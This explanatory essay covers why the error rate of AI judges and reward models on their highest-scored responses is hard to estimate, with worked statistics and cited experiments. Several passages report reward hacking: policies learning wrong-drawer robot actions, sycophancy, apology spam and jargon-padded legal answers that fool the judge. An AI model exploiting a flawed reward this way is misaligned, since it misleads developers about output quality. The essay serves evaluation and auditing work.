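# Why the tail error rate of an AI judge is hard to estimate

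## AI judges and the errors that average accuracy hides

An AI judge is a model that scores or compares the responses of a language model. Developers rely on judges because people cannot read and grade everything a language model writes during training. The language model being judged is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever turns a situation into an action, which here means turning a prompt into a response. A judge whose score trains the policy, or selects among its responses, is a reward model. The usual summary of a judge's mistakes is an average over a benchmark. But training and selection favour the responses with the highest scores, and a judge can be wrong about many of these while being right about most responses overall.

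*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts for testing reward models, includes the question of what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. One response concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene (every angle below 90°, no two sides equal). Another claims that 80° is greater than 90° and answers "obtuse". Someone has to decide which response is correct before the judge can be graded, and that decision is called the gold label. Gold labels usually come from people; for the mathematics questions, Malik and colleagues checked every item by hand. The judge gets the pair right if it scores the acute answer above the obtuse one.

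Pairwise accuracy is the share of such pairs that a judge gets right. Guessing gets 50% right, or 25% on most RewardBench 2 prompts, which have one right response and three wrong ones. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, not the gap between them. They add that accuracy may mislead when the benchmark's pairs differ from what the policy writes during training. Accuracy also gives every pair the same weight, so scoring a wrong response slightly above another poor one lowers a judge's accuracy as much as placing a wrong response at the top of its scale.

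The tail is the small share of responses at the top of the scale, the ones that selection or training will favour. The tail error rate is the share of these responses on which the judge's verdict is wrong. The auditor decides where the tail begins.

### How optimisation concentrates on high scores

Best-of-n is the simpler way to use a reward model. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. Suppose that 1% of the policy's responses contain a confidently stated fabrication, and that the judge wrongly scores those responses above every sound one. Best-of-n then returns a fabrication whenever at least one of the n responses contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With the same policy and judge, that probability rises from 1% for a single response to 4% for n = 4, 15% for n = 16 and 63% for n = 100.

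Real faults seldom outscore every sound response. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved the general result while studying why models agree with users' false beliefs. For each response, let U be the share of ordinary responses to the same prompt that score no higher. The change in a fault's frequency under best-of-n is then

n × Cov(fault, Uⁿ⁻¹),

with the covariance taken over the policy's ordinary responses. The power does the work. With n = 16, a response at the median has a weight of 0.5¹⁵, about 0.00003, while one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 0.86. So the fault's frequency after selection depends almost entirely on how common it is near the top.

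Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes responses with above-average scores more probable and the rest less so. The updated policy then generates new responses, and the cycle repeats. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With that penalty, the ideal final policy gives each response its original probability multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the response's score and β is the strength of optimisation, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

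If the 1% fault adds a fixed bonus to the score of otherwise similar responses, and β times that bonus is 3, the odds of the fault rise by a factor of e³, about 20, and its share rises to 17%. Doubling β raises the share to 80%. Actual training only approximates the formula, but it should also increase the fault's share.

By the same reasoning, some errors are nearly harmless. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified policy and showed that a response scored below the policy's initial average will generally not gain probability. A wrong score in that range usually does little damage, and it can even help if it keeps the policy from settling on a common but mediocre answer. Pairwise accuracy counts these errors the same as any others.

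*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot policy that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer to score camera images of each attempt. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure with probability 0.850, where 0.5 is chance. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the probability was only 0.539. Wrong-drawer failures made up 14% of the untrained policy's attempts and other failures about 69%, so the overall figure mostly measured how well Robometer detected the other, easier failures. Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and barely changed the rate of wrong-drawer failures. In a second task, stacking cubes, wrong-object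 failures rose from 20% to 69% in one of three arrangements, the one where the researchers had predicted a problem.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a milder case in production language models, tracing their habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score responses with creature words higher than responses to the same problem without them. After GPT-5.1 was released, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 2.75 times as often as before, and the habit spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting. The habit affected style rather than correctness, but OpenAI noticed it through complaints and odd conversations, not through a falling evaluation score.

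### Similar accuracy, different results

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts what happens under optimisation. Their best-of-n runs alone needed almost 35 million scored responses, far too many for human graders, so they used one reward model, the "golden model", in place of human preference. They called a reward model meant to match it a "proxy".

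The researchers fine-tuned ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the golden model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how often the proxy ranked benchmark responses the same way the golden model did. They then optimised a policy against the proxy, once with best-of-n and once with PPO, and divided the resulting improvement in golden score by the improvement from optimising against the golden model directly.

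Accuracy did carry some information about the outcome, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO (1 would mean identical orderings). Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak, which seems harsh for 0.75. The more troubling result is that proxies of similar accuracy produced policies with quite different golden scores. As best-of-n selection grew stronger, the golden score hardly dropped with one golden model but fell noticeably for nearly every proxy with another, at similar levels of accuracy.

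If a judge's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy would determine the loss exactly. For example, noise with the same spread as true quality gives 75% accuracy, and half of every point gained in score is then a gain in true quality. Some of the 90 pairs fell well away from the curve this predicts, probably because the errors were not noise of this kind and two reward models can make equally many errors in different places.

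One weakness of this design is that the golden model is itself a reward model, with the same parent and mostly the same training data as its proxies. Random label flips are also a milder source of error than, say, graders who like flattery. Later work with more varied reward models found a weaker link between accuracy and improvement. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, again using a separate reward model as the standard of truth. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, even when harmless errors were not counted.

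Not all of this gap comes from mistakes in the tail. Razin and colleagues proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow if the model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. A disappointing training run is therefore weak evidence of a high tail error rate, and anyone who wants to know that rate has to measure it.

### Benchmark scores against training results

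Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models' scores on a public benchmark, RewardBench 2, with how well the models chose the best of 16 responses to a prompt. The prompts came from seven standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation was strong, at 0.87, but two features of the design tend to raise it. The reward models varied widely in quality, and the responses came from a fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, because stronger policies too often got most of the 16 right, which left little to choose between.

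The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, which began with an average score of 54.1 on nine tests, against 17 reward models. The outcome depended heavily on whether the reward model was on-policy. That term usually describes responses sampled from the policy being trained, but the researchers use it for reward models built from the same model family as the policy.

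| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, familiar prompts (9) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| On-policy, deliberately poor (3) | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Off-policy, or unfamiliar prompts (5) | 65.6–72.9 | 49.2–56.4 | 54.5–58.5 |

The benchmark identifies terrible reward models, but its scores are almost no help in choosing among the nine decent on-policy ones, whose 19-point spread in benchmark score shrinks to about one point after PPO. In the last row, the highest scorer of all 17 (72.9) also made the best choices in best-of-16, yet PPO against it raised the policy only from 54.1 to 54.5. An on-policy model that scored 49.8 raised the policy to 60.2. Across the five models in that row, the PPO results run in exactly the reverse order of the benchmark scores, although five is a small number and the three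 highest scorers are also the three from a different family.

Distribution shift is one plausible explanation. Best-of-16 picks among responses that the unchanged policy already writes, whereas PPO changes the policy so that it writes kinds of responses the benchmark never sampled. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, argues more generally that good prediction on one distribution of responses does not guarantee good prediction on the distribution an optimised policy produces. But the averages in the table cannot distinguish errors at the top of the scale from slow teaching of the kind Razin and colleagues describe. Distinguishing them requires someone to label highly scored responses.

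### Sampling error and the 95% confidence interval

Nobody can label every response, so every measured error rate comes from a sample. On the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, a reward model that Malik and colleagues built from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got 128 of 183 questions right, or 69.9%. Another 183 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. Sampling error is the difference between the rate in a random sample and the rate across all the questions from which it was drawn.

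A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that captures the true rate in 95 of every 100 samples, on average. For 128 out of 183, the interval runs from about 63% to 76%. Any single interval either contains the true rate or misses it, and we can't tell which from the sample alone.

Larger samples give narrower intervals, as the robot experiments illustrate. In simulation, with 512 test attempts for each trained policy, Luo and colleagues found that training with Robometer produced 9.2 percentage points more wrong-drawer failures than training on true completion, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.8 points. On a physical robot, they could run only 120 trials per reward, and the difference was 14.2 points, with an interval from 4.2 to 25.0. This interval excludes zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference, but the size of the difference is very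 uncertain. The difference in success rates on the same robot was −2.5 points, with an interval from −13.3 to 7.5, so it is unclear from those trials which reward led to more successes.

The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, not for wrong gold labels or a sample from the wrong population. A developer who labels 10,000 ordinary responses will get a very narrow interval around the judge's average error rate but will learn very little about its error rate on the top 1% of responses, because only about 100 of the labels fall there.

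### The tasks of an audit

Producing or checking a tail error rate involves several tasks, and their order matters because each choice limits the next. The auditor first defines the tail by naming the policy, the prompts and the strength of selection that the estimate covers. The auditor then chooses a sample size based on how rare the errors may be and how wide an interval is acceptable for the decision. Next, the auditor draws the sample, and a plain random draw may turn up too few errors to be useful. People label the sampled responses, but they make errors and disagree with one another. If there are several candidate judges, the auditor compares them on those labels. Finally, the developer decides whether the same evaluation set can be reused for the next judge when its results have already influenced how that judge was built.

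## Choosing which tail to measure

A tail error rate is a fraction, and the auditor has to decide which responses go in the denominator. They could be the top 1% by score, the responses that best-of-n would return, or the ones that a trained policy would write. An auditor might also care mainly about the best responses, one subject such as coding, or errors serious enough to hurt someone. The same judge has a different error rate under each definition, and the highest can be fifty times the lowest.

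### An invented judge

The numerical examples from here on use an invented judge, because nobody knows a real judge's error rate at every score. The judge gives each response a score and a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. A serious error is a badly wrong verdict, such as accepting medical advice that recommends ten times the safe dose. The judge's serious-error rate is 0.2% for responses scoring below the 99th percentile, 1% for those from the 99th to the 99.9th, and 11% for those above the 99.9th.

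Across all responses, the rate is 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.009 × 1% + 0.001 × 11%, or 0.22%. In the top 1% of scores, nine in ten responses come from the middle band and one in ten from the top band, so the rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2.0%. In the top 0.1%, the rate is 11%.

These rates are easy to confuse with the chance that a response is both in the tail and an error. For the top 1%, that joint chance is 1% × 2.0%, or 0.02% of all responses. For the top 0.1%, it is 0.011%. The joint chance nearly halves as the tail narrows, even though the error rate within the tail rises from 2.0% to 11%. Reporting the joint figure therefore makes a high error rate in the tail look negligible just because the tail is small. The error rate within the tail is the one that matters, because selection and training turn tail responses into the ones people receive.

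A third figure is the share of all errors that fall in the tail. Only 9% of the invented judge's serious errors are in the top 1% of scores, so a developer who studies a random sample of the judge's mistakes will mostly see mistakes from below the tail.

The top 1% also depends on whether the auditor ranks scores across all prompts or within each prompt. Suppose a judge gives higher scores to answers to short factual questions than to essays. A ranking across all prompts would fill the tail with factual answers, and essay prompts might contribute nothing. That tail is right for a developer who pools a large collection of responses and keeps the top 1% as training data, but wrong for best-of-n, which only compares responses to the same prompt. The invented judge avoids this problem because its scores and errors follow the same pattern on every prompt, which will not be true of real judges.

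### The response that best-of-n returns

Best-of-n gives more weight to higher-scoring responses, with no sharp cut-off. It selects a response at score percentile u, written as a fraction, if the other n − 1 responses all score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n responses could be the one selected, so percentile u gets a weight of n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the share of selected responses between percentiles a and b is bⁿ − aⁿ.

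When n = 16, 85.1% of winners come from below the 99th percentile (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.851), 13.3% from between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, and 1.6% from the top 0.1%. The serious-error rate is 0.851 × 0.2% + 0.133 × 1% + 0.016 × 11%, or 0.48%. The same calculation for n = 1,000 gives 7.3%, because 63% of the winners come from the top 0.1%.

| Responses counted | From below the 99th percentile | From the 99th to the 99.9th | From above the 99.9th | Serious-error rate |
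|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.22% |
| Best-of-16 winners | 85.1% | 13.3% | 1.6% | 0.48% |
| Top 1% of scores | 0% | 90% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Best-of-1,000 winners | under 0.01% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 7.3% |
| Top 0.1% of scores | 0% | 0% | 100% | 11% |

Halving the invented judge's error rate below the 99th percentile would lower its average error rate from 0.22% to 0.12% but leave its best-of-1,000 rate at 7.3%. If the developer instead cut the error rate in the top 0.1% from 11% to 1%, the best-of-1,000 rate would fall to 1.0%, while the average would fall only from 0.22% to 0.21%.

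The top 1% is a poor stand-in for either best-of-n rate here, since it overstates the best-of-16 rate about fourfold and understates the best-of-1,000 rate by more than a factor of three. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general limit. If two judges differ only in the top share δ of their scores, their average results under best-of-n can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the full range of possible results, which is roughly nδ when that product is small. A fault confined to the top 0.1% therefore has little effect at n = 16 but can have a large one at n = 1,000. The paper also shows that a pool of responses cannot rule out problems at any n larger than the pool, so finding best-of-32 safe is little evidence that best-of-1,000 is safe.

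There is some evidence that real judges get worse towards the top. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics and programming. They scored the responses with six reward models. Correct responses had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong responses were often more spread out. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the more spread-out set must eventually supply the highest score. Yano and colleagues estimate that the wrong responses catch up at around

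n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²],

where μ_c and μ_w are the mean scores of correct and wrong responses and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations.

For example, suppose correct responses score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong responses have a standard deviation of 1.25, the crossover comes at about n = 3,000. If their standard deviation is 1.5, it comes at about n = 7, though the approximation is poor for small n. Yet a correct response outscores a wrong one 73% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. Pairwise accuracy determines whether going from one response to two helps, but it gives very little information about what happens at n = 1,000.

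The wrong responses that get the top score also seem to be unusual. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) took the highest-scored wrong response to each of a set of competition mathematics problems and counted how many of the sampled responses gave that final answer. For most problems, fewer than five did. As n grew, the chosen answer also switched from right to wrong in more cases, and this happened more with reward models than with a simple majority vote.

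Li and colleagues suggest that reward models score rare answers badly because those answers lie outside their training data. That is plausible, but part of the pattern could arise even if the models scored rare answers as well as common ones. If most wrong answers to a problem appear only once, the highest-scored wrong answer will usually be one of them. Either way, a small sample of ordinary responses will contain few of the mistakes that best-of-n selects.

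The definition of the tail also has to include what the judge is given as input. Gui and colleagues kept a fixed pool of 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and changed only the input to a reward model built on Tulu 3 8B. When the input included the question, answers in the top 1% of scores were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. With the answer alone, the top 1% were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than average, and the best value of n fell from 64 to 4. Later checks suggested that this drop was partly due to the accompanying change in chat format.

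### Training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also favours high scores without using a cut-off. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each score equals its percentile u. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Chasing the Tail* that the ideal trained policy's weight on percentile u is then proportional to e^(u/β). Their β is the size of the penalty, the reciprocal of the β in the previous section, so a small β means strong optimisation.

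Near the top of the scale, this weight is almost the same as the best-of-n weight with n = 1/β. For the invented judge with evenly spread scores, the serious-error rate is 0.48% at 1/β = 16 and 7.3% at 1/β = 1,000. These rates match those for best-of-16 and best-of-1,000 to two significant figures.

The match no longer holds when scores are unevenly spread, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, whereas KL-penalised training depends on the distances between them. If the invented judge's scores are rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and 1/β is 3, the trained policy's serious-error rate is 0.38% with evenly spread scores and 5.4% with normally distributed ones. The ranking and the errors at each percentile are the same in both cases, but under the normal distribution the highest scores are further from the rest, so the policy moves further towards them. An auditor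 who wants this rate therefore needs the actual scores, not just their percentiles.

Zhang and colleagues used the evenly spread case to prove a theorem about where a judge's errors matter. They assume that true quality also spreads evenly from 0 to 1 and that the judge's score is a function f of true quality, so two equally good responses always get the same score. The average true quality of the trained policy's responses is then

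∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du ÷ [β(e^(1/β) − 1)],

where f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of a response with score u. The KL divergence from the original policy is the same for every f, which makes for a fair comparison between judges.

With 1/β = 16 and a perfect judge, the formula implies that the trained policy's response beats one from the original policy 93.8% of the time. Reversing the judge's ranking of the best 10% of responses lowers this to 91.7%. Reversing only its ranking of the worst 10% lowers the original 93.8% by about a millionth of a percentage point.

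The theorem gives a clear reason to care about the top of the scale, but its assumptions are strong. They rule out cases where two equally good responses get different scores, which is how most of the faults that worry developers show up, such as a preference for long or flattering responses. The 2-point loss in the example is also small because reversing the best 10% only reorders good responses. A judge that put terrible responses at the top would cause a much larger loss.

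### Accuracy on high-quality responses

An auditor could define the tail by true quality instead of by score. Errors in this tail show whether the judge can tell excellent responses from good ones. The tail includes excellent responses that the judge underrates, which a tail of high scores would miss. But it excludes bad responses that the judge overrates, which are usually the dangerous ones.

Zhang and colleagues measured something close to this. Their judge was a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini decided which ones a response met, and the score was the weighted share of criteria met. They then improved the rubrics by giving GPT-4.1 pairs of responses and asking it to add criteria that separated them. "Great" pairs came from a stronger model than "good" pairs.

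They tested each version of the rubrics on 1,000 prompts, once with pairs of responses in what they call the high-reward region and once with pairs in the low-reward region. They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, against each version and measured how often it beat Qwen3-8B, a more capable model from the same family.

| Rubrics | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs | Win rate after training, general prompts |
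|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 31.3% |
| Improved with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 33.5% |
| With one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 36.8% |
| With four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 38.7% |
| With four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 39.7% |

Accuracy rose by up to 9 points on high-reward pairs and by less than 4 on low-reward pairs, and the win rate mostly followed high-reward accuracy. In the last row, high-reward accuracy dips while the win rate still rises, but the dip is small enough to be sampling error. Three features of the test make it unsafe to read the 40.3% as worse than guessing and conclude that rubrics are useless at the top of the scale.

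Zhang and colleagues counted a tie, where the rubric gives both responses the same score, as an error, whereas a coin flip would be right half the time. Ties are probably more common among high-reward pairs, because strong responses tend to meet most of the criteria, so accuracy on those pairs is lowered the most. If 30% of them had tied, for instance, 40.3% would correspond to 58% accuracy on the pairs that the rubric did separate.

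The regions were defined by which model wrote the responses, with high-reward pairs coming from Qwen3-8B and low-reward pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base. Two responses from the stronger model are likely to be closer in quality, and therefore harder to rank, so even a judge that was equally precise everywhere would be somewhat less accurate on the high-reward pairs. The stronger model also writes some poor responses, which should make its pairs a little easier to rank and narrow the accuracy gap between the regions. Neither region consists of the responses that the rubric scored highest. Because the theorem's weight depends on the score, the experiment does not directly measure the quantity in the theorem, and the error rate among top-scored responses could be higher or lower than these figures suggest.

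Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for both the rubrics and the correct verdicts, to avoid a mismatch between the preferences behind the rubrics and those behind the test. Shared preferences and mistakes should raise agreement, so accuracy against human verdicts would probably be lower in both regions. GPT-4.1 also had to pick a winner even when two responses were nearly equal. A rubric can't predict an arbitrary choice, so this lowers agreement, but by a smaller amount.

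The experiment is decent evidence that telling strong responses apart more accurately helps training. But the 40–49% accuracy should not be used to estimate the tail error rate of another judge, or even of the same judge on pairs drawn differently.

### Harmful errors and severe errors

Shang and colleagues used their analysis of harmless errors to define harm-aware accuracy. It counts a misranked pair as an error only if the worse response scores at least as high as the policy's average for that prompt.

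Suppose the judge gives the better response a 2 and the worse one a 3. If the policy's responses average 1, training will tend to make the worse response more common, and the pair counts as an error. If the policy's responses average 4, training will generally make both responses rarer, and the pair counts as correct. The same judge can therefore have a different harm-aware accuracy with each policy, and with the same policy later in training.

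This is a looser definition of a tail than the others, since half of all responses may score above average. Also, if the response that scored 2 was the best one the policy could write, training will suppress it, and harm-aware accuracy will not count this serious mistake. Shang and colleagues found that the measure usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, though still weakly.

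They also tried giving less weight to pairs that the policy was unlikely to write, but this did not consistently help. The idea came from their proof that wrong scores on sufficiently improbable responses have little effect on training. How improbable a response must be depends on the length of training. The bound on its probability shrinks exponentially as training goes on, so rare tail errors can still matter in a long run. Best-of-n lacks this protection, because with a large enough n it will draw the rare response and return it immediately.

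Severity can also separate errors that matter from those that don't. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured severity by the error margin, which is how far the judge scored the worse response above the better one. They trained two reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the same human comparisons. The first used only which response people preferred, while the second also used how strongly they preferred it. On a standard benchmark, the first model made 433 errors with an average margin of 3.827, and the second made 282 errors with an average margin of 0.501. The first model's largest margins were around 20, while the second's never exceeded 2.5.

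The drop in the number of errors is a fair comparison, but the drop in margins is harder to interpret because each reward model has its own scale. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any ranking. The second model's training also penalized large gaps between preference levels, which may well have compressed its scores. Some of the 87% reduction in the average margin could therefore come from a change of scale. Dividing each margin by the standard deviation of that model's scores would make the comparison more meaningful.

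An error's margin also doesn't measure the harm the error causes. A wrong dose is dangerous whether the judge prefers it by a little or a lot, and best-of-n returns the top response however small its lead. This is why the invented judge's serious errors are defined by their consequences. An auditor who uses such a definition has to write down what counts as serious before anyone labels a response, and has to report that the rate covers only serious errors, since it can be far lower than the rate for all errors.

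### The worst category

The tail error rate is an average, so it can hide a high error rate in one category. Suppose ten subjects contribute equally to the invented judge's top 1%. The overall error rate of 2.0% could mean 2% in every subject, or 20% in coding and no errors in the other nine.

Gui and colleagues found a real pattern of this kind when they tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than responses overall, and all six were on the same programming test. With one of those reward models, Starling-7B, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a program chosen at random.

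Ordinary ranking accuracy, calculated for each task, predicted where a lower n would help about as well as the tail measurement did. Gui and colleagues scored both sets of predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tail measurement got 0.983 and ranking accuracy got 0.972. So for moderate selection, an auditor may learn most of what they need by splitting an ordinary accuracy figure by category. But the top eighth is a very wide tail. Best-of-32 returns a response from the top 0.1% only 3% of the time, so this experiment could not have detected a fault like the invented judge's.

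An auditor who reports the worst category should choose the list of categories in advance. The highest of several measured rates tends to overstate the true rate, and this is a bigger problem when comparing candidate judges.

### Cut-offs chosen after seeing the labels

The same bias affects the cut-off for the tail. The invented judge's serious-error rate is exactly 1% from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile. Suppose an auditor who doesn't know this divides the range into nine equal slices and labels 100 random responses from each. The sample with the most errors will contain 2.7 on average, although the expected number in each sample is 1. There is a 98% chance that at least one sample will contain no errors.

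An auditor who notices the slice with many errors and decides that the tail starts there will report a rate that is too high. A developer who wants to release the judge can just as easily justify a cut-off that selects a slice with few errors, and report a rate that is too low. Either can make this mistake honestly, by looking at the results and then picking the cut-off that seems most informative. The usual 95% confidence interval will not account for this choice, because it is calculated as if the cut-off did not depend on the labels.

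The simple solution is to fix the cut-off first, based on how the developer will use the judge. If the plan is best-of-16, n fully determines the weights. When nobody knows where the judge goes wrong, the auditor can split the data. Gui and colleagues used one half to look for a bad tail and choose a limit on n, and the other half to check whether the limit helped. They then swapped the halves and repeated this, a method called cross-fitting. Splitting the data loses some precision because each half contains fewer errors, but chance patterns in the first half usually won't reappear in the second.

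### How training moves the tail

A cut-off fixed in advance, such as the top 1%, can select different responses after training. Suppose the developer applies best-of-16 with the invented judge, and an auditor then examines the top 1% of the responses it returns. Those responses come from the top 0.06% of the original distribution. Although the judge has not changed, their serious-error rate is 11%, compared with 2.0% for the original top 1%. Ideal KL-penalised training with 1/β = 16 and evenly spread scores would have nearly the same effect.

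If the auditor keeps the original score as the cut-off instead, the error rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.1%, but the tail grows from 1% of responses to 15%. Both descriptions are correct, so a report that gives only one of them can be misleading.

This reweighting covers only responses that the original policy could already write, and it keeps the error rate at each score fixed. Actual training can also change that error rate by making formerly rare kinds of response common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies until training collapsed.

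*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives a more detailed example from legal reasoning. After training against an imperfect reward, the policy's answers contained more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The policy got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. A labeled set of the original policy's highest-scored answers would probably have included few in this style.

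An auditor estimating the tail error rate therefore has to specify which version of the policy wrote the responses. Once training has changed the policy, the auditor needs either fresh labels or a defensible way to apply the old error rates to the new policy. The old rates can be reused only if the old sample included enough of the responses that the new policy tends to produce.

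## How many labelled responses a rare error rate needs

After defining the tail, the auditor has to decide how many responses people should label. A random sample of ordinary responses is a poor start because few of them fall in the tail. If people label 1,000, only about ten will come from the top 1% of scores, where the invented judge has a serious-error rate of 2.0%. The chance that the judge makes no serious errors on those ten is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%.

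Scoring is much cheaper than labelling, so a better plan is to have the judge score 50,000 responses, each to a different prompt, and ask people to label only the top 500. About ten of these will be serious errors. The count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about three, so the auditor could easily find seven errors or thirteen and estimate the rate at 1.4% or 2.6%. If the auditor finds ten, the exact 95% interval, explained below, runs from 0.96% to 3.65%. A developer who would reject any judge with a tail error rate above 5% can stop labelling there, but one whose limit is 3% can't yet decide, because the interval includes rates on both sides of 3%.

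When a sample contains plenty of errors, the 95% interval extends about 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of the estimate, where p is the true rate and n is the number of labels. For an interval of plus or minus a fraction r of the rate, the auditor therefore needs

n ≈ 3.84(1 − p) / (r²p).

With p = 2% and r = 1/4, n is about 3,000, and the interval runs from roughly 1.5% to 2.5%. Those 3,000 labels would include about 60 errors. Measuring any other rare rate to within a quarter of its value also takes about 60 errors, so the rarer the errors, the more labels the auditor needs. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels.

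| Responses labelled | Serious-error rate | Expected errors in 500 labels | Chance of no errors in 500 | Labels for ± a quarter of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% of scores | 11% | 55 | almost 0% | 500 |
| Best-of-1,000 winners | 7.3% | 37 | almost 0% | 780 |
| Top 1% of scores | 2.0% | 10 | 0.004% | 3,000 |
| Best-of-16 winners | 0.48% | 2.4 | 9% | 13,000 |
| All | 0.22% | 1.1 | 33% | 28,000 |

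These figures assume that every gold label is correct, which is optimistic.

### Exact and Wilson intervals

The formula for the width contains the true rate, which the auditor doesn't know, so the usual solution is to substitute the measured rate. This is the normal approximation. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, and it works well only when the sample contains many errors. If the auditor finds no errors, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even if the sample had only ten responses. If there are one to three errors in 500 labels, the interval extends below zero.

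The bootstrap, which recalculates the rate on many samples drawn with replacement from the original sample, has the same problem. If the original sample contains no errors, none of the resamples will contain any either.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested these methods in their ICML machine learning conference paper, *Position*, using simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions and models whose true accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap's coverage was also below 95%.

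That 92.5% is an average over mostly moderate accuracies, and rare errors are a harder case. With a true rate of 2% and 100 labels, the normal interval contains the true rate 87% of the time, mainly because 13% of samples have no errors. The paper's title warns against using the CLT with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but even 500 are not quite enough here. With 500 labels, the interval misses the true rate 7% of the time, and in nine out of ten of those misses it lies entirely below the true rate, so a wrong interval usually makes the judge look safer than it is. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a sample size at which the approximation becomes safe, which seems right because the number of errors matters more.

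The exact interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, comes directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors. If the auditor finds k errors in n labels, the upper end is the rate p at which k or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.025,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i responses from n. The lower end is the rate at which k or more errors would occur 2.5% of the time, or zero if k is zero. For example, if the true rate were 3.65%, samples of 500 would contain 18 errors on average, and only one sample in 40 would contain ten or fewer.

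The Wilson interval keeps the normal distribution but works out the spread separately for each candidate rate. It contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p̂ is the measured rate. Because the right-hand side uses p instead of p̂, the interval keeps a sensible width when p̂ is zero.

| Method | Interval for 10 errors in 500 labels | How often it contains a true rate of 2% |
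|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.77% to 3.23% | 92.8% |
| Wilson | 1.09% to 3.64% | 96.4% |
| Exact | 0.96% to 3.65% | 97.7% |

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than it needs to be. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer Wilson intervals, or Bayesian intervals that treat all rates as equally likely before anyone sees the labels. For an audit meant to rule out a high tail error rate, the exact interval's guarantee is probably worth the extra width, and the upper ends of the intervals are nearly the same here.

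### The rule of three

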